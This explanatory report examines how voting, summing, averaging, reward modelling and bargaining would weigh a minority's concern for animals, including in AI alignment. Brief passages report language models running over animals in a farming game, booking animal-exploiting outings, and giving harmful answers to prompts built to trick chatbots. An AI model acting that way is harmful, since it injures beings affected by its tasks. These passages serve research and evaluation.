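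Multiplying the strength of each interest by the probability that the being can feel anything would reduce the weight of ants and of digital minds that may not feel, but not the weight of a large population that certainly does. Extrapolation might also help, since Moret's AI looks for what all the beings would agree on, and humans would have no reason to agree to their own replacement. He acknowledges that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after extrapolation, but thinks this uncertainty is less dangerous than leaving the squirrel out. That may be right for squirrels, but it is much harder to judge for beings that outnumber humans by millions to one.

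### Imposing a minority's view

Most people would probably not vote for an AI that gave animals' interests equal consideration. Yudkowsky says that the AI's builders should try not to be "jerks", and in his view writing animals in would mean siding with people who care about them against people who don't. A devout programmer who was just as certain might insist that the AI follow scripture. Yudkowsky adds that a humans-only rule is simpler. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that humans have a clear reason to build an AI that cares directly about animals, since it would care about them more than humans do.

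Moret answers that this objection assumes only humans have a claim to representation. On one view of democracy, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, and the AI's decisions would affect animals too. He adds that if people had made this choice long ago, a rule that seemed fair to those in power would have left out many powerless humans, and their descendants would now wish the decision-makers had looked at the moral reasons instead. As for simplicity, extrapolating a single person would be simpler still, and nobody thinks that would be better.

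Neither option is neutral. Leaving animals out imposes the majority's view on the ten supporters, and on the animals if their interests matter, while writing them in imposes the supporters' view on the other ninety people. Animal welfare differs from the devout programmer's scripture because there is evidence that animals can suffer, and much of the public accepts it. But the public disagrees about how much that suffering should count against human interests, and a programmer who wrote animals in would be settling that question for everyone.

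A developer can also decide how much weight an AI model gives animals by writing it into the model's instructions, without combining anyone's values. This can protect animals when a vote or a sum of human preferences would not. People who care about animals will still care whatever the company does, but the company can easily delete that protection from the next version of the instructions.

Moret does not recommend trying his proposal. An attempt that nearly succeeded might be worse than a less ambitious plan, for instance if the AI created vast numbers of digital minds because it valued them but failed to detect that they were suffering. A fault could even reverse the goal, so that the AI worked against the wishes of every sentient being. He also warns that if some of the people in charge strongly preferred ordinary CEV, pressing them to include animals could cause a backlash that left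 the animals worse off than accepting indirect counting would have.

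## Majority voting and the strength of a minority's preference

In the hundred-person example, the rule protecting the animals loses a majority vote 90 to 10 at either strength of concern, and would still lose if each supporter stood to gain a million units. A committed minority affects the result only through the number of votes it casts, so its influence depends on how everyone else's votes split.

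### The voter in the middle

Suppose voters are choosing among options that lie on a line, such as how many cents to add to the price of an egg to pay for better housing for hens. Suppose each voter has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. The median voter is the person in the middle when everyone lines up in order of their favourite amount. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that the median voter's favourite beats every other amount in a head-to-head vote, because the median voter and everyone who prefers less form a majority against any higher amount, and the median voter and everyone who prefers more form a majority against any lower one.

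Suppose thirty people want to add nothing, sixty want to add 1 cent and ten want to add 50 cents. Ranked by amount, the 50th and 51st people both want 1 cent, so 1 cent wins. If the ten raised their demand to 5 euros, the average would rise from 5.6 cents to 50.6, but the vote would still settle on 1 cent. The result would also be the same if the ten moved away. Their strong concern has no effect on the outcome, which is decided by the mild concern of the sixty.

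### When ten people decide

The ten matter when the other ninety split almost evenly. Suppose there are three options: keeping the animals' present conditions, reforming them, and abolishing animal farming.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Present conditions | Reform | Abolition |
| 45 | Reform | Present conditions | Abolition |
| 10 | Abolition | Reform | Present conditions |

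Reform beats present conditions by 55 to 45 and abolition by 90 to 10. The ten who most want abolition don't get it, but without them reform and present conditions would tie at 45 votes each.

The ten could easily lose this influence. Reform wins only if at least 41 of the ninety prefer it to present conditions. With 40, the vote is a tie, and with fewer, reform loses. The ten must also accept reform as a second choice. Some abolitionists think reform makes people more comfortable with eating animals, and if all ten ranked it last, present conditions would win 55 to 45. Someone must also put reform on the ballot, because abolition loses to present conditions 90 to 10.

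Majority voting gives each person's preference equal weight, however strong it is. Ten people with a faint preference for abolition would affect the result as much as ten who think about caged hens every day.

### Three real votes

Voters have decided several measures on farmed animals directly, and the results vary a lot.

| Place and date | Measure | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 6 November 2018 | Proposition 12: minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, including those behind imported products | 62.7% | 37.3% |
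| Switzerland, 25 September 2022 | Constitutional ban on factory farming | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| Denver, 5 November 2024 | Ordinance 309: ban on slaughterhouses in the city | about 36% | about 64% |

The votes in California and Denver seem to fit the three-option example, with reform winning and abolition losing. California's Proposition 12 let farmers keep farming in roomier buildings, whereas Denver's measure would have closed the city's only slaughterhouse, a lamb plant with about 160 workers.

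Switzerland fits less well, because its "ban" was mostly a reform. According to *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland*, a review of the defeat by Peter, a co-president of the group Sentience Politics, the proposal would have given cows, pigs and chickens regular access to the outdoors and considerably more space. Farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt, and imports would have had to take account of the new standards. Yet figures from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office show that only one half-canton voted in favour, which PoultryMed's *Swiss reject initiative to ban factory farming* (2022) identifies as Basel City.

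Existing law probably explains some of the difference. Peter says the main dispute was whether Swiss law was already strict enough, and the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative* describes that law as among the strictest in the world. Switzerland had phased out battery cages decades earlier, while Proposition 12 was partly about removing them.

The median voter result shows how this could matter. Suppose animal protection is measured from 0 to 10, and the median voter in both places wants a 5 and votes for whichever option is nearer. A move from 2 to 6 passes because 6 is nearer to 5 than 2 is, but an equally large move from 4 to 8 fails because 4 is nearer. Californians and the Swiss could therefore care equally about animals and still vote in opposite ways if they start from different levels of protection.

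Cost was probably another factor. The Swiss government recommended a no vote, citing trade agreements, higher costs for farmers and higher food prices, according to PoultryMed. *Swiss reject ban on factory farming to avert price crisis* (Food Ingredients First, 2022) reports a claim by Michel Darbellay of the Swiss farmers' union that animal products would have cost 20% to 40% more. He opposed the measure, but a voter who believed his figure had a much stronger reason to vote no than a shopper facing an extra €1.10 a year for eggs. Cost can't explain everything, though. On the day Denver kept its slaughterhouse, its voters also rejected a ban on selling fur, even though the ban would have cost most of them nothing.

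Campaign money may have mattered too. Supporters of Proposition 12 far outspent their opponents, while in Denver the opponents had much more money. Three votes in different places, on different questions and with different campaigns, aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The results also don't measure cosmopolitan concern. Supporters of Proposition 12 also campaigned on food safety, so some people may have voted yes to protect their own health. In Switzerland, some no voters may have cared about animals but thought the law already protected them. Swiss turnout was 52.3%, so about one in five eligible voters voted for the measure. The count would be the same whether yes voters cared intensely or hardly at all.

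### Buying extra votes

Quadratic voting is meant to reflect how strongly people care without letting the most passionate decide the result on their own. Each person can cast several votes on an issue, but n votes cost n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Buying n votes costs n² credits, so each vote costs more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the nth 2n − 1. Suppose each extra vote raises a person's chance of winning by the same small amount k, and winning is worth g credits to them. They do best by buying the number of votes that maximizes kgn − n², which is n = kg/2. Someone who would gain twelve times as much therefore buys twelve times as many votes. If every vote cost the same, each person would buy either none or as many as they could afford, and the number of votes would no longer track how much they cared.

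To apply this to the hundred-person example, let a person buy one vote for each unit they would gain or lose.

| | Supporters gain 12 each | Supporters gain 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per supporter | 12 | 5 |
| Credits per supporter | 144 | 25 |
| Total votes for the rule | 120 | 50 |
| Total votes against the rule | 90 | 90 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

These results match those from adding up everyone's gains and losses, but here people reveal the strength of their preferences themselves by spending credits on votes. The animals' own gain of 1,000 units is still not counted, because animals have no credits.

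Organisers usually give everyone an equal budget of credits to spread over several issues, so the outcome depends on the size of the budget. With 100 credits, each supporter can cast 10 votes on the animals, and the ten still win by 100 to 90. With 64 credits, each can cast only 8, and they lose by 90 to 80. The range of issues matters even more. If the animals were the only issue and unspent credits were worthless, everyone would spend all their credits. With 100 credits each, the ten would then lose by 900 to 100, the same split as in a majority vote. Quadratic voting helps the ten only if the ninety have something else they would rather spend credits on.

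Charging real money for votes would avoid that problem, but a rich shopper could then outvote a poor supporter. Collusion is another weakness. One person needs 144 credits to cast twelve votes, but twelve people casting one vote each need only 12 in total, so a group can get the same influence with fewer credits by recruiting friends to vote. Industry groups could do this as easily as animal advocates.

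Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019 to rank spending bills, giving each member 100 credits. Some projects on public input to AI have also recorded how strongly participants hold their preferences. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes a team, Inclusive.AI, that let participants spread voting tokens over many statements. Many of the funded teams also found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next, so a single vote may record only a temporary opinion.

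### Saving votes and blocking decisions

Under storable votes, an idea from the economist Alessandra Casella, each person receives one vote per decision and can save it for a later decision they care about more. The ten supporters would have to sit out nine decisions to outvote the ninety on the tenth, by 100 votes to 90. Giving up their say on roads, schools and taxes is some evidence that they care. But if the ninety saw this coming, they could each save one vote and win easily. Trading votes across issues, a form of moral trade, also relies on people's willingness to give up influence elsewhere.

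A veto lets a person or group block a decision alone. It protects whatever already exists, so it would help the ten only if somebody proposed removing protections the animals already had. In the example the ten want a change, so a veto would help their opponents. The Swiss factory farming initiative faced a mild version of this. Changing the constitution requires a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters, so the initiative would have needed far more than a narrow win in the big cities.

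### A public vote on rules for an AI model

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to vote on rules for an AI model. The rules were for Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, its "constitution". Anthropic's employees had written the existing list of 58 principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the participants helped to write another.

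The participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275.

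*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", but the rule was stricter. Software sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares together. If everyone in one group and half of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement that 85% of each group supported would have just missed it, with a score of 0.7225. Merging similar statements left 75 principles.

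Huang and colleagues chose this rule partly to guard against the "tyranny of the majority". How well it would protect the ten supporters depends on how the software grouped them. Suppose the ninety back a principle that cheap food matters more than animal welfare, and the ten reject it. If the ten form one group and the ninety the other, the score is 0 × 1 = 0, so the principle fails. If each group contains five of the ten and forty-five of the ninety, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it passes. The software used only two groups, based on votes about chatbots in general, so people who care strongly about animals could easily have ended up in both.

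Even if the ten had their own group, it would only help them block principles. A principle in favour of animals that all ten supported would still need the agreement of 72.3% of the ninety. The rule therefore works like a veto for any minority that the software identifies as a group. It also ignores how strongly participants feel, since someone who felt desperate about a statement could only click "agree" once.

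None of the 75 principles mentions animals, and neither do the 21 starting statements or the 58 principles that Anthropic's employees wrote. Several refer specifically to people, such as choosing the response "that most contributes to the good of humans". Huang and colleagues quote some of the rejected statements, including that AI "should have emotion" and "should be an ordained minister", and none of those concerns animals. They quote only examples, so we can't tell whether any participant proposed a statement about animals.

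This doesn't show that the public is indifferent, because the instructions asked for rules for a chatbot, and few people would think of hens when writing those. The starting statements were about users, rights, politics and threats to humanity. They may also have shaped what people thought the exercise was for, although the researchers doubt that these examples affected the result much.

One principle in the public constitution, to choose the response that "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty", may have covered animals without naming them. Huang and colleagues asked a model trained on this constitution and a model trained on Anthropic's whether to ban dogfights to the death. The first answered that dogfighting was cruel and should "absolutely be banned", while the second declined to give advice. This was a single question, and Anthropic's constitution also opposed cruelty, so the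 principle alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the public model's broader tendency to discourage harm where the other model disengaged.

### Newer exercises

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise of about the same size that the company ran that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its own rules for its models. It concentrated on preferences that were "shared across the crowd", which makes it hard for a minority's concern to change anything. OpenAI also chose the questions, and it acknowledges that this choice shaped the feedback.

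The exercise did collect evidence of how strongly participants felt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes their ratings, from −10 to 10, of what a good answer should do. The full dataset keeps conflicting views. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per question, chosen by average rating, and the researchers warn that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". If ten people rated a criterion about animals at 10 and ninety rated it at 0, its average would be 1, and the criterion would be unlikely to make the shorter version.

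In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project also surveyed 1,057 people in 67 countries about using AI to understand animal communication, working with the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that develops such tools. Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* (2025) reports that 60% thought animals should take part in human democracy in some way, whether through votes, advisory roles or human proxies. This is far more than one would guess from the 75 principles, but the question brought up animals explicitly and didn't ask people to give anything up for them.

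Support also shrank as the options became more specific. Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?* reports that 42.6% would give an animal a legal representative if AI gave people better insight into its needs. Asked to choose the best of three ways to protect animals, 63.2% chose building relationships and communication with them, 25.0% chose including all voices in shared decisions, and 11.8% chose legal rights and representation. Legal rights would come last in a vote on first choices, and second choices couldn't change the winner because building relationships already had a majority.

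## Adding and averaging values

In the hundred-person example, adding up everyone's gains and losses can protect the animals when a majority vote would not. John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about choices between lotteries, which are options with uncertain results, such as a policy with a 60% chance of raising egg prices. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, meaning that they give every outcome a number (its utility) and average these numbers, weighted by probability. He assumed the group does the same, and that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too (Pareto indifference). Under these assumptions, the group's value for an outcome must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

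In a simple example, option X gives Ann 10 utility and Ben 0, option Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and option Z gives each of them 5. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives each an expected 5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and Z, and the group must be too. The group's value for the coin toss is halfway between its values for X and Y, so its value for Z must be as well. The same reasoning applies to every mix of gains and losses, so the group's value must be the sum of each person's utility multiplied by a fixed weight. Many critics object to the theorem because a group that preferred Z for being fairer would violate one of its conditions.

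*Measure of Morality* (2025) adds two conditions that bring the result closer to ordinary addition. Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, which makes every weight positive. Impartiality requires the group's ranking to stay the same if people swap utilities, which makes the weights equal. Strong Pareto gives the ten supporters a modest guarantee that the group would protect the animals if doing so made nobody worse off and the other ninety people were truly indifferent.

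Without a way to set the weights, the theorem rules out very little. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) explains that if people's preferences are diverse enough, any ranking that follows expected utility is some weighted combination of those preferences. In the hundred-person example, equal weights favour protection by 120 to 90, but doubling the weight of the ninety puts protection behind, 120 to 180. The theorem also doesn't determine whose utilities to add. If the animals have utilities, a designer could include them too, which is direct counting.

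### Dilution

Suppose each person ranks outcomes by adding up welfare and gives every human a weight of 1. Person i gives every animal a weight of a_i, which may be 0. If H is total human welfare and A is total animal welfare, person i's value for an outcome is H + a_i × A. Adding these values over n people gives n × H + (a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n) × A. Dividing by n doesn't change the ranking and gives H + m × A, where m is the average of the a_i. The group therefore gives each animal the average of its members' weights.

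If 10% of people give an animal 0.5 and the rest give 0, the average is 0.05, so a unit for an animal counts for a twentieth of a unit for a human. Averaging has diluted the supporters' concern tenfold. The median weight is 0. The difference matters when a rule costs 100 people 1 unit each and gives each protected animal 1 unit:

| Weight used | Value | Animals needed to outweigh the human loss |
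|---|---|---|
| A supporter's own | 0.5 | More than 200 |
| The average | 0.05 | More than 2,000 |
| The median | 0 | No number is enough |

Even if averaging gives non-humans a small weight, their interests can decide the outcome when there are many of them. If a hen's interests had 0.05 times the weight of a person's, the 135.2 million caged hens in the EU would count for as much as 6.8 million people who each stood to gain the same amount as a hen.

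Widespread mild concern changes the median more than the average. If sixty of the ninety gave an animal 0.02, the median would rise from 0 to 0.02, while the average would only rise from 0.05 to 0.062. Extreme views affect the average more, so it is easier to manipulate. The ten supporters could raise the average to 0.5, the weight they actually want, by claiming to give each animal 5. If the supporters were honest, one hostile person who claimed to give each animal −5 would cancel out their combined weight.

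The formula also treats each weight as a value, when it may partly be a belief. Two people might agree that anything that suffers matters as much as a human but disagree about whether bees suffer. If ten people put the chance that they do at 50% and ninety put it at 0, averaging gives a bee a weight of 0.05, even though people disagree only about a fact that better evidence might settle. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities and fails when they use their own. This limitation is serious for digital minds because people disagree widely about whether sentient AI already exists.

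### Comparing one person's units with another's

The hundred-person example assumes that a unit is the same size for everyone. People's choices can't confirm this, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten wouldn't change any choice they make. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that Harsanyi's theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of the utility numbers already means something. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) explains that weights can be absorbed into the utilities to give an unweighted sum, so giving Ann ten times the weight is the same as multiplying her utilities by ten.

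One response is to rescale everyone's utilities so that each person has the same total stake. Each supporter's stake falls from 12 units to 1, the same as everyone else's, and protection loses by 10 to 90. With a single decision between two options, this rescaling turns adding into majority voting.

The case for rescaling is that people's values have no natural common unit, so any choice of scale needs a justification, and giving everyone equal stakes is a simple way to give them equal influence. Rescaling also stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating or by having unusually intense desires.

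An objection to rescaling is that it discards differences in how strongly people care, which made adding attractive. The farmer in Jaca would count as much as a shopper who pays slightly more for eggs. Rescaling also penalises people who care about many beings. Suppose each person in the dilution example has one unit of concern to spread over the 100 people and 1,000 animals. An indifferent person gives each human 1/100. A supporter, who still gives an animal half as much as a human, gives each human 1/600 and each animal 1/1,200. Adding these shares makes an animal count for 1/110 of a human instead of 1/20.

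Rescaling over many decisions does less damage, but it has a similar bias. Suppose the community also has to decide about a road. Each of the ninety has 1 unit at stake on the animals and 24 on the road, and each of the ten supporters has 12 on the animals and 13 on the road, so everyone's total is 25. After each total is rescaled to 1, protection wins 4.8 to 3.6. If the supporters care as much about the road as everyone else does, their total rises to 36 and protection loses 3.3 to 3.6, because they care about the animals on top of what others care about.

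A better approach may be to set the scale by something everyone experiences. In the example, higher food prices count as a loss of 1 unit for everybody, and a supporter values protecting the animals at 13 times that. This keeps the strength of the supporters' concern, but a rich supporter who barely notices higher prices would appear to care enormously about the animals. The dilution formula instead sets the scale by a human's welfare, which works only if the ten supporters and the other ninety people value that welfare equally. None of these scales is neutral, and in the hundred-person example the choice between them decides whether the animals are protected.

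### How training adds up raters

Developers of language models make this choice too, often without intending to, during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They look for the scoring function that best predicts raters' choices between pairs of answers. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that someone's chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, and 2 means 88%.

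The method was designed for a single set of preferences with some random error, but developers pool the choices of many raters who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that scores fitted to these pooled choices rank the options exactly as a Borda count would, given enough data and equal coverage of all pairs. The three-option example from the discussion of voting illustrates this. The table gives the share of the hundred people who prefer each option to each of the others.

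| Option | Against reform | Against present conditions | Against abolition | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | – | 55% | 90% | 72.5% | 145 |
| Present conditions | 45% | – | 90% | 67.5% | 135 |
| Abolition | 10% | 10% | – | 10% | 20 |

If abolition's score is set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 2.1 for present conditions and 2.3 for reform. The model would therefore learn to favour reform.

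Comparisons don't record how strongly raters feel. In both versions of the hundred-person example, ninety people choose one option and ten choose the other, so the data are identical and the model learns to leave the animals unprotected. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If raters gave each option a number instead, fitting the scores by least squares would recover the average, though the raters' scales would still have to be comparable.

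Their result can also be written as a form of rescaling. An option's Borda count is its average position in the raters' rankings, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Training on comparisons therefore puts everyone on the same scale and tends to give extreme preferences less weight than a plain sum would. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm this can do with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. That slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the grant. But the researchers warn that serving people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

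The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Suppose they also compare a slightly worse version of present conditions, which everyone ranks just below the original. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, present conditions get 235 points and reform gets 200, even though nobody has changed their mind and reform still beats present conditions by 55 to 45. Raters can also exploit the method by misreporting their views. With the original three options, if the 45 people who favour present conditions falsely rank reform last, reform drops to 100 points and present conditions win with 135.

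A concern that everyone shares can also get lost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof about scoring functions that add up weighted features of an answer. When two answers differ only slightly, such a function can rank the worse one higher even if every rater agrees which is better. This might happen with two recipes that differ only in the source of their eggs.

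### Protecting raters in the minority

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "minority erasure", the loss of rare but important preferences, among the likely failures of this kind of training. One remedy is to detect disagreement before averaging. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the scoring function gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed about the answer or judged it by different standards.

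They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were. They then checked how often the scoring function gave a harmful answer the higher score when the prompt was designed to trick a chatbot. With ordinary training, this happened 25.1% of the time. With a version of the new method that marked down answers with a wide range of scores, it happened 13.4% of the time, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Marking down such answers could steer a chatbot away from answers that people who care about animals find appalling, but also away from answers that only those people want, so it works more like a veto than like extra votes.

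Other researchers want to give minorities a share of the influence. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes training methods that aim to represent groups in proportion to their size. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to reduce many raters' rankings to a few scoring functions, each of which could train its own model. With ten scoring functions, a tenth of the raters could reasonably claim one. The paper proves that one kind of proportionality is always achievable when preferences follow the pattern behind the median voter result, as they do in the three-option example.

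Proportional methods suit chatbots better than laws. A company can run ten models with different values, but a law either bans a cage or allows it. A country could instead divide up a series of decisions, so that if 10% of people support a ban, they get their way on about 10% of the decisions. This would help animals if the supporters could choose which decisions. These methods still weight each group by its size and ignore how much its members care.

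### How current models treat animals

Several research teams have recently tested how language models treat animals. A model's attitudes come from both the text it first learned from and later training, so these tests can't isolate the effect of pooling raters' judgments, but they do show the combined effect of the whole process on concern for animals.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. They judged using animals for fur to be wrong more often (49%) than using them for meat (28%), which roughly matches Western norms. In another test, the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models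 went along with 59% of the sentences about pigs, cows and chickens, and refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

On a questionnaire that scores speciesism from 1 to 7, seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, below the American average of about 3.6. But when asked which of two sinking boats to rescue, the models nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than American adults or children did. A hundred animals would count for five humans at the diluted weight of 0.05, so in this test the models acted more like the median person in the dilution example than like the average. There are other possible reasons for saving the human, such as a longer expected life. When researchers described a human and a chimpanzee as having equal mental capacities, the models favoured neither, while people still favoured the human.

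A model's actions can differ from its statements. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, asked ten models to book outings for enthusiastic travellers who didn't mention animal welfare. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the two worst did so 19% of the time. The harmful outing was always the closest match to the request, so the low scores partly reflect models following the customer's apparent wishes. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places, scores rose by 17 to 77 points.

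In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a farming game and had to decide whether to run over animals in their way or use a little extra fuel to go around them. Most detours used 2 units, from a tank that held 208 in one example game. The researchers told the models that the game would score their morality, but did not define it. Under those instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals and GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. Terra also brought in the best harvest, so a model could spare nearly all the animals and still harvest well. When the researchers removed the reference to morality, all six reasoning models ran over more than 84% of the animals. Keeping the reference but adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%.

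These results don't fit a model that gives animals any fixed weight, such as 0.05. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, written from an animal advocate's point of view, suggests that models may have "highly context-dependent habits" instead of general values, and that current training probably can't give moral principles precise relative weights. If that is right, a developer who calculated the public's average concern for animals would have no reliable way to put that number into a model. The company that writes the instructions would have far more influence than the people whose values went into the average.

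Later training can also weaken a concern that developers add on purpose. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models first learned compassion for animals from extra training documents and were then trained further on either general helpfulness or code. The models trained on code did better than those trained on helpfulness on ANIMA, a test of reasoning about animal welfare, in every language tested. Helpfulness training also lowered scores on a broader test of moral reasoning in English by 25.5 percentage points.

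### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of votes on humans against animals comes from a website about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories on nine kinds of choice, including humans against pets. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The young were spared 49 percentage points more often than the old. The paper charts the gap between humans and pets but doesn't give a number. If that gap was 50 to 60 points, people spared the pets in a fifth to a quarter of the choices.

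The preference for humans was much weaker in a group of countries that included Latin America and some places with French influence. Visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent the world's population. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that men outnumbered women three to one among those who filled in the questionnaire about themselves, and that the most common age was 18. The only animals were dogs and cats, which most people probably like more than hens. The dilemmas designed to compare species always had equal numbers on each side, from one against one to five against five, so they show that most people would save one human over one dog, but not how many dogs would outweigh a human, which the dilution formula requires.

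*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) built a system from about 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine voters. The system learned a model of each voter's preferences, combined these into one summary model, and used that to choose between outcomes in real time. The researchers checked its choices against a Borda count of the voters' predicted rankings. If most voters prefer to spare the human and the situations are otherwise alike, a system like this would spare the human every time, even though a sizeable minority of choices favored the animal. That matches the German government's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving, which put human life above animal life. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found a similar preference in many language models.

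A proportional rule would let the minority decide some cases. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested such rules on Moral Machine data over 100 rounds of decisions, with a model of each country's preferences as a voter. Proportionality makes sense when a later decision can compensate the losing side. In a car crash, it could mean letting a person die so that pet lovers get their share of the decisions. Few people would accept that, and many pet lovers probably wouldn't either.

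## Bargaining over resources

Bargaining can give a minority far more influence than a proportional rule would, or none, because the outcome depends on what each side wants and on what happens if they fail to agree.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose a will leaves €100,000 to a farmer and an animal sanctuary, on condition that they agree how to divide it. If they can't agree, neither gets anything. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. This agreement is now called the *Nash bargaining solution*. If both value every euro equally, they split the money evenly, since in thousands of euros 50 × 50 is 2,500, while 60 × 40 is 2,400.

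A party with a better fallback gets a better deal. Suppose the farmer would receive €40,000 from elsewhere if the talks failed. Only what he gets above €40,000 then counts as a gain. The product of the two gains is largest when he takes €70,000 and the sanctuary takes €30,000, with each gaining €30,000.

A party that is easily satisfied gets a smaller share. Someone has *linear preferences* if each further unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last, and *satiable preferences* if a modest amount nearly meets them. Suppose the farmer has no fallback and mainly wants a new roof, and his satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, so four times the money gives him only twice the satisfaction. At an even split, moving €1,000 from him to the sanctuary lowers his satisfaction by about 1% and raises the sanctuary's gain by 2%, so the product of their gains goes up. The product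 is highest when he has about €33,000.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. No other agreement would make someone better off and nobody worse off, parties in identical positions get identical results, and the agreement stays the same if an option the parties would not have chosen is removed or if all of one party's utilities are multiplied by a constant. Because multiplying by a constant changes nothing, nobody has to compare one person's units with another's, as adding utilities would require, and a party gets nothing extra for caring more about everything. In the hundred-person example, the bargain is the same whether the ten supporters gain 12 units each or 5.

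### Ninety satiable people and ten linear ones

Suppose a majority of ninety people and a minority of ten divide one stock of resources, and nobody gets anything if they fail to agree. The majority gets a share x, and the minority spends the remaining 1 − x on non-humans. If everyone's preferences are linear, the product of all hundred gains is proportional to x⁹⁰(1 − x)¹⁰. This product is largest at x = 0.9, so the minority's causes get 10% of the resources, which is also the minority's share of the population.

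The result changes greatly if the ninety are satiable. Suppose each of them has utility ln(1 + 1,000,000x), which rises steeply at first and then flattens out. A tenth of the stock then gives each of them 83% of the utility they would get from all of it. The ten still value the remainder linearly.

To find the peak of the product, compare percentage changes again. Moving a tiny slice of the stock to the majority raises each of the ninety's utility by about 1/x times the slice. As a proportion of the utility they already have, that is 1/(x × ln(1 + 1,000,000x)). The same slice lowers the gain of each of the ten by a proportion of 1/(1 − x). The product peaks where ninety of the first changes balance ten of the second:

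90 / (x × ln(1 + 1,000,000x)) = 10 / (1 − x)

Rearranging gives 9(1 − x) = x × ln(1 + 1,000,000x). At x = 0.41 the left side is 5.31 and the right side is 0.41 × 12.92 = 5.30, so the majority takes about 41% and the minority's causes get about 59%. Comparing the product at other divisions confirms this. The product is very large, so the table gives its logarithm, which peaks at the same division.

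| Majority's share | Utility of each of the ninety | Minority's share | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.61 | 70% | 224.5 |
| 41% | 12.92 | 59% | 225.0 |
| 50% | 13.12 | 50% | 224.8 |
| 90% | 13.71 | 10% | 212.6 |

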